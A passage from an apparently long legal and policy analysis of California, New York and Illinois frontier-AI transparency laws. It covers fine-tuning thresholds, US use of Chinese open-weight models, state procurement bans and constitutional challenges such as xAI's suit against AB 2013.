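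### When fine-tuning makes a frontier developer

The acts count the original training run towards a model's total operations. If a Californian company lightly fine-tuned a Chinese model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the result would therefore be a frontier model, but the company would not necessarily be a frontier developer.

The California and New York definitions also require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A fine-tuner has used only the computing power for its own training. The state could argue that the threshold also includes the original training run, no matter who did it. But the rule about earlier runs has a purpose even if it covers only a developer's own runs, since it stops the developer from resetting its count with each new version. The broader reading would also make a student who adapted a large model on a rented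 computer responsible for a transparency report, and California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The reach of Illinois's law is harder to predict because its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" but does not state how much of that computing power the person must have used. The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical cases.

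| Case | Original developer's operations | Fine-tuner's operations | Frontier model? | Is the fine-tuner a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light changes to a smaller model | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^21 | No | No |
| Light changes to a frontier model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^21 | Yes | Probably not in California or New York; arguable in Illinois |
| Heavy training that takes the total past the threshold | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not in California or New York; arguable in Illinois |
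| Heavy training above the threshold on its own | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes in all three states |

In the third case, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company alone has used 10^26 operations, so perhaps nobody has to report on it in California or New York.

Composer 2 was well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from its base, K2.5. Pretraining K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which would put the total at roughly 2.3 × 10^25, or 23 percent of the threshold. To reach the threshold, Cursor would have had to use about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot used for pretraining. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Training K2.5 on another 10 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.002 percent of the threshold.

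California had considered a clearer rule, which companies could have checked against their own computing use. The vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly analysis. It would also have required the original developer to take steps against downstream misuse. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 imposes no such downstream liability.

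The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, contained the draft clause on companies that modify a frontier model. It also said that an original developer would not become responsible when an unaffiliated company modified its model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that a Senate committee backed the amendment 13 to 0 the next day. Two more amendments followed, and the sentences on modified models were gone by the time the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May. The deletion doesn't show which result legislators wanted, since they may have objected to the rule or thought it unnecessary.

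Even a fine-tuner that did qualify would face only the lighter duties, with no civil penalty, unless it was a large frontier developer.

California's earlier law on documenting training data may matter more to these companies, because it has no compute threshold and can apply to a fine-tuned version of an existing model. A company in San Jose that adapts Qwen for the public can describe the data it added, but it depends on Alibaba's disclosures for the rest. The law therefore gives American companies a reason to ask Chinese laboratories for information, though the laboratories can decline.

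### How much Americans use Chinese models

Nobody has a complete count of how much open models are used because, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, anyone can run one on their own computers and no central source records it. Their brief relies mainly on Hugging Face data. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on the site from August 2024 to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of the site's new fine-tuned or derivative models were based on Chinese ones.

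Those figures are global, and downloads are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated test may download the same file every night. Derivatives show what developers experiment with, but many are never used.

OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many different models, measures use more directly by counting tokens. According to press tallies of its rankings, Chinese models processed about 4.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 February 2026 and American models about 2.9 trillion, the first week in which Chinese models led. A little under half of OpenRouter's users are American, according to press accounts. Its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of American use, because the service attracts developers who shop around on price and doesn't count use by large companies that buy directly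 from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

Chinese developers' own apps seem much less popular in the United States. A January 2026 Microsoft report, which estimated national use of AI tools from the company's product data, found that DeepSeek's service had a large share in China, Russia and parts of Africa but a small one in North America. The weights appear to be used more widely than the apps. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the San Francisco company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025, from his own impression rather than a survey, that about 80 percent of the start-ups he saw using open models used Chinese ones. He thought only 20 to 30 percent of start-ups used open models at all, so that comes to 16 to 24 percent of start-ups.

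### What the makers earn

Chinese developers' open models are widely used, but judging by their published figures, the developers earn little money from the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the developers' income from open models as indirect. The developers hope that people who adopt the free weights will later buy cloud services, support or access to a hosted version, but it is uncertain how well this will work.

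In a rare disclosure in March 2025, DeepSeek said it would have earned about $562,000 in one day if it had charged its full R1 price for every token it served. That comes to around $205 million a year from all countries. DeepSeek added that its actual revenue was much lower because its website and app were free and it gave discounts. MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported revenue of about $79 million for 2025, a little over 70 percent of it from outside mainland China. Even if every foreign customer had been American, its US revenue would have been less than $60 million, and much of that came from consumer apps, not from models that other companies host.

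Moonshot may have earned money from Composer 2, since it described Cursor's use of K2.5 through Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The companies have not published the terms. Such a deal would give an American customer, and perhaps a state, more influence over the developer than a free download does.

### Why shutting a developer out achieves little

A laboratory that only gives away its weights has almost no Californian profit to lose, and even one that sells access there would keep its influence if the state barred its service. If California barred DeepSeek's hosted service, DeepSeek would lose its paying customers in the state, but they could switch to an American cloud company that runs the same model. The ban might help DeepSeek's American hosting competitors without reducing the use of its models.

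If a court ordered Alibaba to stop distributing Qwen3, existing copies would keep working, and Alibaba could not withdraw permission to use them because the model's Apache licence is irrevocable. A laboratory's threat to leave California is also weak, since legislators know that Californians could keep using its open-weight model.

Exclusion would matter more over time. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026, and a company that could not get the newer model would gradually fall behind its competitors. But a state would have to keep out new weights as well as old ones. Established American companies with lawyers would be the most likely to obey such a ban, while a developer in Sacramento can download either from a server in another country.

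### Government devices and purchasing

States have acted fastest on the technology they use themselves. Texas governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after the company released R1. New York followed on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February, and other states, including South Dakota, Oklahoma and Kansas, also adopted restrictions. In January 2026 Texas added Alibaba, Xiaomi and several Chinese AI start-ups to its list of prohibited technologies.

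The governors were mainly worried about espionage and data going to China, not catastrophic risk, so New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state devices and networks. Those orders don't clearly cover a DeepSeek model that Microsoft runs in an American data centre, which sends no data to Hangzhou. Texas's longer list is more awkward for vendors, because a software company that has built its product on Qwen might have to ask whether state agencies can still buy it.

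DeepSeek has not announced any change in response to these bans, and it had little reason to make one. The governors did not offer to lift the bans if DeepSeek published a safety framework or stored data in the United States, and it earned almost no revenue from state employees using its free app. South Korea, by contrast, told DeepSeek what to fix and let the app return afterwards.

Purchasing rules can set conditions instead of excluding a company. In March 2026 Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards. A state could ask every vendor to name the base model in its product and supply the original developer's safety documents. The vendor would want the contract even if the developer had no interest in California. If the developer refused to provide the documents, the vendor could switch to another base model, and the developer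 would lose at least some adoption. But Moonshot or Alibaba would not care much about losing a state's business unless its agencies bought a lot of AI software.

### Business customers

Private buyers could ask for the same documents. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, written about the act's earlier version, predicts that most New York businesses will not be regulated directly but may be affected through checks on their vendors. An insurer in Chicago might refuse to buy a product unless the seller can show that the underlying model's developer has a framework.

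Meinhardt and colleagues report that the federal government's AI testing centre found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible to attack than comparable American ones, which gives buyers a reason to question the laboratory. They add that running a model on a trusted American host greatly reduces the risk to the user's data. A buyer whose main concern is privacy may therefore not need to ask the laboratory for anything.

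A customer also needs to know which model it is buying. Cursor did not name K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, and none of the three state acts required it to. The credit condition in Moonshot's licence came closer to requiring disclosure than any of the acts did. Cursor said it was following the licence through its agreement with Fireworks.

There is no public example of a Chinese laboratory publishing a safety framework because an American customer demanded one. However, an outside institution has obtained more information from DeepSeek. The company wanted to publish its R1 paper in Nature, which gave the journal's reviewers leverage, and the team added details about safety in response to their comments. The paper was published in September 2025 with a 12-page safety report.

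### Whether hosts and repositories should have duties

A legislature could go further and regulate the companies that supply the weights. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, regulates repositories. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download the weights of a generative AI system may not knowingly offer one that fails to put lasting disclosures in the images, video or audio it creates. The repository must comply wherever the developer is located.

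Supporters of such duties can argue that they would be easier to enforce. Hugging Face and the large cloud companies have American staff, assets and lawyers, so a state could reach them without the Hague Convention or a Chinese court. They are also far fewer than the laboratories and users. A modest rule might require a host to display the developer's transparency report, or a notice that none exists, beside any model above the threshold. This might also encourage the laboratory to comply, because it wants its model on the sites where developers look. Complying with AB 853 should take a Chinese laboratory little extra work, because China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

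Few models would need checking at first. Crowell & Moring put the number trained with more than 10^26 operations at only a handful in 2026, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But a repository would have to find them among more than two million uploads, many from students, universities and hobbyists, and it can't measure training compute from the finished weights. If the penalties were high, its safest response would be to remove doubtful models, including derivatives that researchers had made for harmless purposes. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that open releases allow closer outside scrutiny of models, which the frontier acts are partly meant to encourage.

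Removal also leaves other copies available. Alibaba runs its own repository, ModelScope, and Mistral released one of its best-known models in 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network. Researchers who moved to these sources would lose Hugging Face's scans for malicious files. Businesses that could no longer rent a Chinese model from an American cloud company might use its developer's own service, putting their data under a Chinese company's control. California would then lose an American intermediary it could regulate, even though the rule was meant to give the state more influence over Chinese models.

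These objections are stronger against a duty on free repositories than against one on paid hosts. Paid hosts such as Amazon and Fireworks choose which models to offer, charge for them and can ask a laboratory for documents before listing one. A duty limited to commercial hosting of models above the threshold would not affect research downloads. It would also miss anyone who runs the weights privately, and a laboratory could refuse to supply the documents. The state could then require the American host to tell its customers about the refusal or drop the model, but it still could not make the laboratory write a framework.

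## Constitutional limits on a state's reach beyond its borders

A developer that can be sued in a state's courts can still argue that the US Constitution forbids the law. It could claim that the state has intruded on interstate commerce, foreign trade or foreign policy, which the Constitution leaves largely to the federal government. It could also claim that a duty to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. The free-speech claim is the bigger threat to the three frontier AI laws, because federal judges have blocked several of California's reporting laws on free-speech grounds since 2024.

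No ruling on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had been publicly reported by the end of November 2026. Predictions about how courts will treat these laws rest on decisions about pork, ethanol and medical waste, and on two pending cases about climate reports and AI training data.

### Favouring local companies

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with other countries. Courts have inferred that this grant also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted, and they call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down a law that treats local businesses better than outside ones. In *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey ban on importing other states' waste, because New Jersey's own waste filled landfills just as quickly.

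Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws it considers discriminates in this way. The laws' uniform compute and revenue thresholds support that view. Much of SB 53's burden also falls on Californian companies, which can lobby their own legislators. New York and Illinois are more open to a charge of unfairness because their laws mostly burden companies based elsewhere.

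One provision of the RAISE Act, the research exemption for New York's universities, does favour locals. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine property tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly Maine residents, so a Massachusetts university could reasonably challenge New York's exemption. But it would first have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is beyond most university budgets. A court could also fix the problem by widening or removing the exemption without changing the companies' duties.

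### Rules that change conduct elsewhere

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the pork producers challenging Proposition 12 relied mainly on what they called an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. They did not claim discrimination. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports that all nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the earlier cases behind it involved states protecting their own businesses or consumers at other states' expense. He added that a near-automatic ban would threaten the many ordinary state laws that have large effects in other states.

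*Ross* therefore defeats the simplest objection to the AI laws, that a California law forces a developer in Seattle to change what it does. Some limits remain, though critics and defenders disagree about how strong they are. American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, notes in *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* that a state still can't tie its local prices to prices charged elsewhere. It also points to a footnote in *Ross* suggesting that some laws may exceed a state's territory under the Constitution's "horizontal separation of powers", even if they don't violate the Commerce Clause. The Civitas Institute, a Texas research centre, argues that these limits are well established and that judges have enforced them too laxly, with some appeals courts applying the Commerce Clause limit only to price laws. In testimony to a House committee, Frazier cited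 a 2024 article by the law professors Ruth Mason and Michael Knoll on scholars' doubts about the whole doctrine.

Two pre-*Ross* decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give a better idea of where the limit might be. In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), Midwestern ethanol producers challenged California's fuel standard, which scored each fuel on the greenhouse gases from its whole life, including farming, refining and transport. Fuel from an Iowa refinery that ran on coal power got a worse score. The court held that California was not regulating the refinery, because the standard applied only to fuel sold in California. The state could give producers a reason to pollute less in Iowa as long as it did so through its own market.

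In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped Californian officials from penalising a medical waste company. Daniels collected waste from Californian hospitals and sent some of it to Kentucky and Indiana, where its disposal methods were legal. The officials penalised the company for not incinerating that waste as California's law required. The court ruled against them because they were trying to control disposal that took place entirely in other states, and it didn't matter that the waste had come from California.

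SB 53 resembles the fuel standard when a developer sells access to its model in California. The developer must publish certain documents, and California can argue that it is setting terms for its own market. If California applied SB 53 to a laboratory that trained and sold a model only in China, the case would be much more like *Daniels*, with an even weaker connection to California. A challenger could use this example to attack SB 53, but a court could avoid the constitutional question by applying California's presumption against extraterritorial reach. New York avoids most of this difficulty because the RAISE Act has an in-state limit.

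The framework also covers work done far from any sale, such as protecting weights in an overseas data centre. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, considered an Indiana law on e-cigarette liquid. The law allowed sales in Indiana only if the manufacturer followed rules on how it ran its factory, including its sinks, cleaning products and contracts with security firms. The court said Indiana could regulate the liquid's purity or labels, but not how factories in other states operated.

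A developer could compare Indiana's factory rules to Illinois's audit, which examines a company's internal controls wherever the company is. Illinois has two good replies. SB 315 mostly lets developers choose their own controls, whereas Indiana dictated them. *Legato Vapors* also predates *Ross*, in which the Supreme Court let California set conditions for pig farms in Iowa. *Legato Vapors* is still precedent, but it is hard to see why a state that can set the size of pig pens elsewhere could not check whether a developer follows its own safety plan.

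*Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in the University of Pennsylvania's Regulatory Review, argues that the debate has neglected constitutional limits on legislating beyond a state's borders, and names the RAISE Act among the state laws at issue. xAI made a similar complaint about Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, according to Cahill (2026), *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. But the most comparable court ruling so far favours the states. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* reports that a federal trial court dismissed the extraterritoriality claim against two Californian laws that require large companies, including those based in other states, to publish climate information.

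### Weighing the burden against the benefit

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be unconstitutional if it burdens interstate commerce too much relative to its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which involved a company that grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know where the high-quality melons came from. Complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the state's interest in its reputation did not justify that expense.

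Under the *Pike* test, courts uphold a neutral law that serves a legitimate local interest unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefit". They also consider whether the state could have achieved the same goal with less effect on interstate business. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes the test in a series on using *Pike* against state AI laws.

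The pork producers used this argument too, and the justices split over it in an unusual way.

| Justices in *Ross* | Did the producers plausibly claim a substantial burden? | Could judges weigh that burden against this law's benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Five justices thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, and six thought judges could do the weighing, but the producers needed both points and only four justices agreed with them on both. The Federalist Society records that those four would have sent the case back for reconsideration. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) explains that the view of Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would in effect have ended *Pike* balancing if it had won a majority. It did not, and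 Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* notes that Chief Justice John Roberts expressly counted a majority for keeping the test.

AI developers could therefore bring a *Pike* claim, and a court might be more willing to weigh it than the pork producers' claim. Barrett thought judges had no way to compare money with moral concern for pigs, but they are more used to comparing money with safety. That comparison doesn't help developers much, though. The hypothetical $3 million a year for a framework from the earlier examples is at most 0.6 percent of the revenue of any company large enough to need one, while the pork producers claimed a 9 percent increase in production costs. The states, for their part, would point to the risk of an incident that kills more than 50 people.

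a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues that some recent state AI proposals have out-of-state costs that substantially outweigh their in-state benefits. Applied to frameworks, the better version of this argument attacks the benefit. The leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, and a document doesn't stop an attack. Illinois and New York also gain little by requiring a company to publish what California already makes it publish.

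But duplicate duties add little cost, even if they also add little benefit. One framework written to New York's more detailed standard should largely satisfy all three states, and a developer that meets New York's reporting deadlines will also meet the others'. The constitutional argument against these laws would be much stronger if other states demanded different capability thresholds or incompatible tests. Illinois's audit is the current requirement most likely to be challenged, because an audit costs more than writing a document and no other state requires one.

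Critics also say that AI is a more national business than farming. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* makes this point under the heading "AI Is Not Pencils or Pork Bellies". The idea goes back at least to *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), in which a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law on indecent material online, partly because a website could not then keep New Yorkers out. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says today's objections to state AI laws date from that period, when complying with separate state rules online was often technically impossible.

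Location checks have since made it much easier to treat one state's users differently, which helps a state defend a rule on chatbot conversations. They don't help with published frameworks, but it does no harm if someone in Nevada reads a California filing.

### Trade with other countries

Courts review state laws more strictly when they affect foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), Los Angeles County taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which Japan already taxed in full. Japan did not tax American containers. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it taxed the same property twice and prevented the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. Japan might have retaliated against the whole country over the county's tax.

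Fifteen years later, in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court made the one-voice test much easier for states to pass. California taxed multinational groups on a share of their worldwide income. Barclays, a British bank, objected, and so did the British government, which prepared to retaliate. The Court upheld the tax because Congress had known about the dispute for years and had chosen not to ban California's method. The executive branch had opposed the method, but its statements did not have the force of law.

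Under *Barclays*, a protest from China or the EU would probably not defeat SB 53, nor would a White House speech against state AI laws. Congress also knows about the state laws and has not displaced them. A Chinese developer would have a stronger argument if it could show that its legal duties directly conflict. China's Data Security Law might bar it from giving stored records to American authorities, while an Illinois auditor must see unredacted documents. American judges usually respond to such a conflict by adjusting what they order from the particular company, so the argument would support an exception better than it would support striking down the law.

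### Foreign policy

States can't run their own foreign policy. In 1996, Massachusetts tried to punish Burma's military government by restricting state purchases from companies that did business there. Congress soon passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal sanctions displaced the state's law, because the president could not bargain with Burma by offering to lift restrictions that Massachusetts kept in place.

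*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for California because the Supreme Court struck down a disclosure law. To help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid money, California had required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The president had meanwhile signed agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement through an international commission. The Court held, five to four, that California's law conflicted with this foreign policy, although nothing in the agreements expressly banned state disclosure rules.

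The policy in *Garamendi* came from formal agreements with foreign governments. Developers could point out that the White House also prefers voluntary commitments on AI, but those commitments are between the president and American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described its earlier cases on agreements like those in *Garamendi* as a narrow group about settling claims against foreign governments and nationals.

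The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 does little to change this, because talks create no rule for a state law to contradict, though an agreement might. If the two governments promised to exchange reports of AI incidents only through a confidential national channel, a Chinese laboratory could argue that a separate report to Illinois undermined the agreement. But if the agreement did not address domestic safety reporting, the case would be easier for the state than *Garamendi*.

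A state law aimed at China would be much more vulnerable than the three existing laws, which apply the same rules to companies from any country. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the full Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to bring insurance claims. No federal law conflicted with it, but the court objected that California was taking a position on a foreign policy question outside its normal responsibilities. The federal judge who blocked Montana's TikTok ban also thought the state had probably strayed into foreign affairs, because so much of its defence of the ban was about China.

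A legislature that wants better information about Chinese models is therefore safer asking every company for it. A purchasing rule could face the same constitutional problem, because the Massachusetts law in *Crosby* was itself a purchasing rule. Requiring every vendor to name its base model would be easier to defend than refusing to buy from any company that deals with Moonshot.

### Compelled speech

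The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that prohibit it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three standards courts use for compelled disclosure. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone says. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the state usually loses. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

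The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

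Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual business disclosures. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, that changed after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that abortion was not an uncontroversial subject and that the notice probably violated the First Amendment.

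The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which X challenged a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar content. The trial judge had allowed the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. It suggested that the state could still require a company to publish its existing moderation policies. That year the court also blocked a requirement that online services report on the risks they pose to children, because companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful.

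A safety framework partly describes a developer's existing policy, and *X Corp.* seemed to let states require such descriptions. It also contains the developer's opinions about dangers that may never arise, which the children's case makes harder for states to require.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first court test of an AI transparency law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued in December 2025. According to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI argued that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, that consumers care how a product performs rather than what data went into it, and that California was trying to influence its models' views by asking about bias. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considered the law modest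 on its face but thought the complaint was worth following as a preview of constitutional arguments.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the required summaries of training data as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether the developer trained the model on medical data. He found that the law's text says nothing about steering a model's views, and that the language about bias came from a group that had supported the bill.

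Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He was inclined to think that the summaries met *Zauderer*. Under *Central Hudson*, he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence, but had not shown that it was likely to win. He also rejected the claim that the law was too vague, because although "high-level summary" may be unclear by itself, the law lists the topics a summary must cover.

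xAI appealed. According to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied that the law served an important interest in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reports. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, described the judges as sceptical of xAI. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

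Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The danger comes from xAI's free-speech claim. Its trade-secret argument would be harder to apply to SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets. Its vagueness argument would also be difficult to reuse, because SB 53 lists what a framework must cover and defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and dollar losses.

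### Facts and predictions

A ruling on climate disclosure may matter more to the frontier AI laws than the ruling on training data. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups had challenged two state laws, SB 253 and SB 261. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on how climate change threatens their business.

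The court allowed SB 253's requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority saw these figures as factual, tied to the company's operations and useful to investors, much like product warnings. The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies found that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent where such reporting was mandatory. The court did not allow the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those reports concerned others' conduct and were not commercial speech.

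The court blocked all of SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court objected to making companies predict uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The state could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the basic emissions reports, reasoning that information doesn't become commercial speech merely because an investor might find it useful. All these rulings are preliminary, and the losing sides had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing.

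The table applies this reasoning to SB 53. The comparisons are inferences from rulings on other laws.

| Duty in SB 53 | Closest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| State a model's release date, languages and intended uses | Training-data summaries; a company's own emissions | Probably survives |
| Describe existing safeguards and security | Existing moderation policies in *X Corp.* | Probably survives, with less certainty |
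| Assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary | Climate-risk reports under SB 261 | Most at risk |
| Report a past incident to the state | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
| Follow the published framework | Rules against breaking promises to customers | Little First Amendment difficulty |

A developer challenging the risk assessments would argue that they resemble the reports required by SB 261. The developer has to predict events that have never happened, under headings the legislature chose, on a subject that politicians and scientists dispute. Much of the risk also depends on what other people do with the model, which makes it similar to the supplier emissions that California could not make companies report. The assessments mainly benefit potential victims of a disaster, who may never buy the product, so the link to a sale is weak.

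California could answer that an AI company built and tested its model, while no single company controls the climate. A developer's summary of its own test is closer to a fact about its operations than a forecast of climate policy is. SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and doesn't require developers to agree that AI is dangerous. Customers and investors also have an ordinary commercial interest in whether a model might cause a billion dollars of damage. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to decide what to do about them.

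These are good answers, but the state has no study showing that published frameworks prevent AI disasters, whereas it could show the court that emissions reporting had reduced emissions. It would therefore have to rely more on its interest in informing people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports that approach, arguing in the xAI case that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

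If courts applied strict scrutiny to the risk assessments, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. California would have more trouble showing that publication was necessary, since it could require developers to send the assessments only to a state office. Courts might still block that requirement, since the Ninth Circuit blocked the reports on risks to children even though the state had to keep them confidential.

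### Whom a ruling would protect

A Ninth Circuit decision binds federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. A developer could lose in San Francisco and win in Chicago, or the reverse, until the Supreme Court settles the question.

A victory might also protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a policy for everyone when an order protecting only the plaintiffs would be enough. xAI asked for an order stopping California from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI. If xAI won a similar order against SB 53, Anthropic and Alibaba would still have to comply with it, though either could cite the decision in its own suit.

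A Chinese laboratory might find it harder to challenge a duty to publish under the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. That case concerned groups fighting HIV overseas, and courts have not settled how it applies to a company that writes in Hangzhou for readers in California. An American subsidiary would have rights of its own, but SB 53 puts its duties on whoever trained the model. A laboratory without American operations could therefore still have to publish even if its American competitors persuaded a court to lift the duty for them.

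## What developers have done since the laws took effect

SB 53 is the only one of the three acts whose duties applied in 2026, so almost all of the first year's evidence on the California effect concerns that law. The clearest evidence would be a developer in Seattle, Paris or Hangzhou that changed its practices everywhere because of SB 53. What OpenAI and Anthropic do is weaker evidence, because both are based in California and the state can sue them there. Practices that a company had adopted by mid-2025 are not evidence of the effect, because they predate the law.

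Two features of SB 53 make it hard to tell how developers have responded to the law. A framework doesn't have to mention the act, so a company may comply by using a document it wrote for other reasons. Developers also send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence.

### Who has published what

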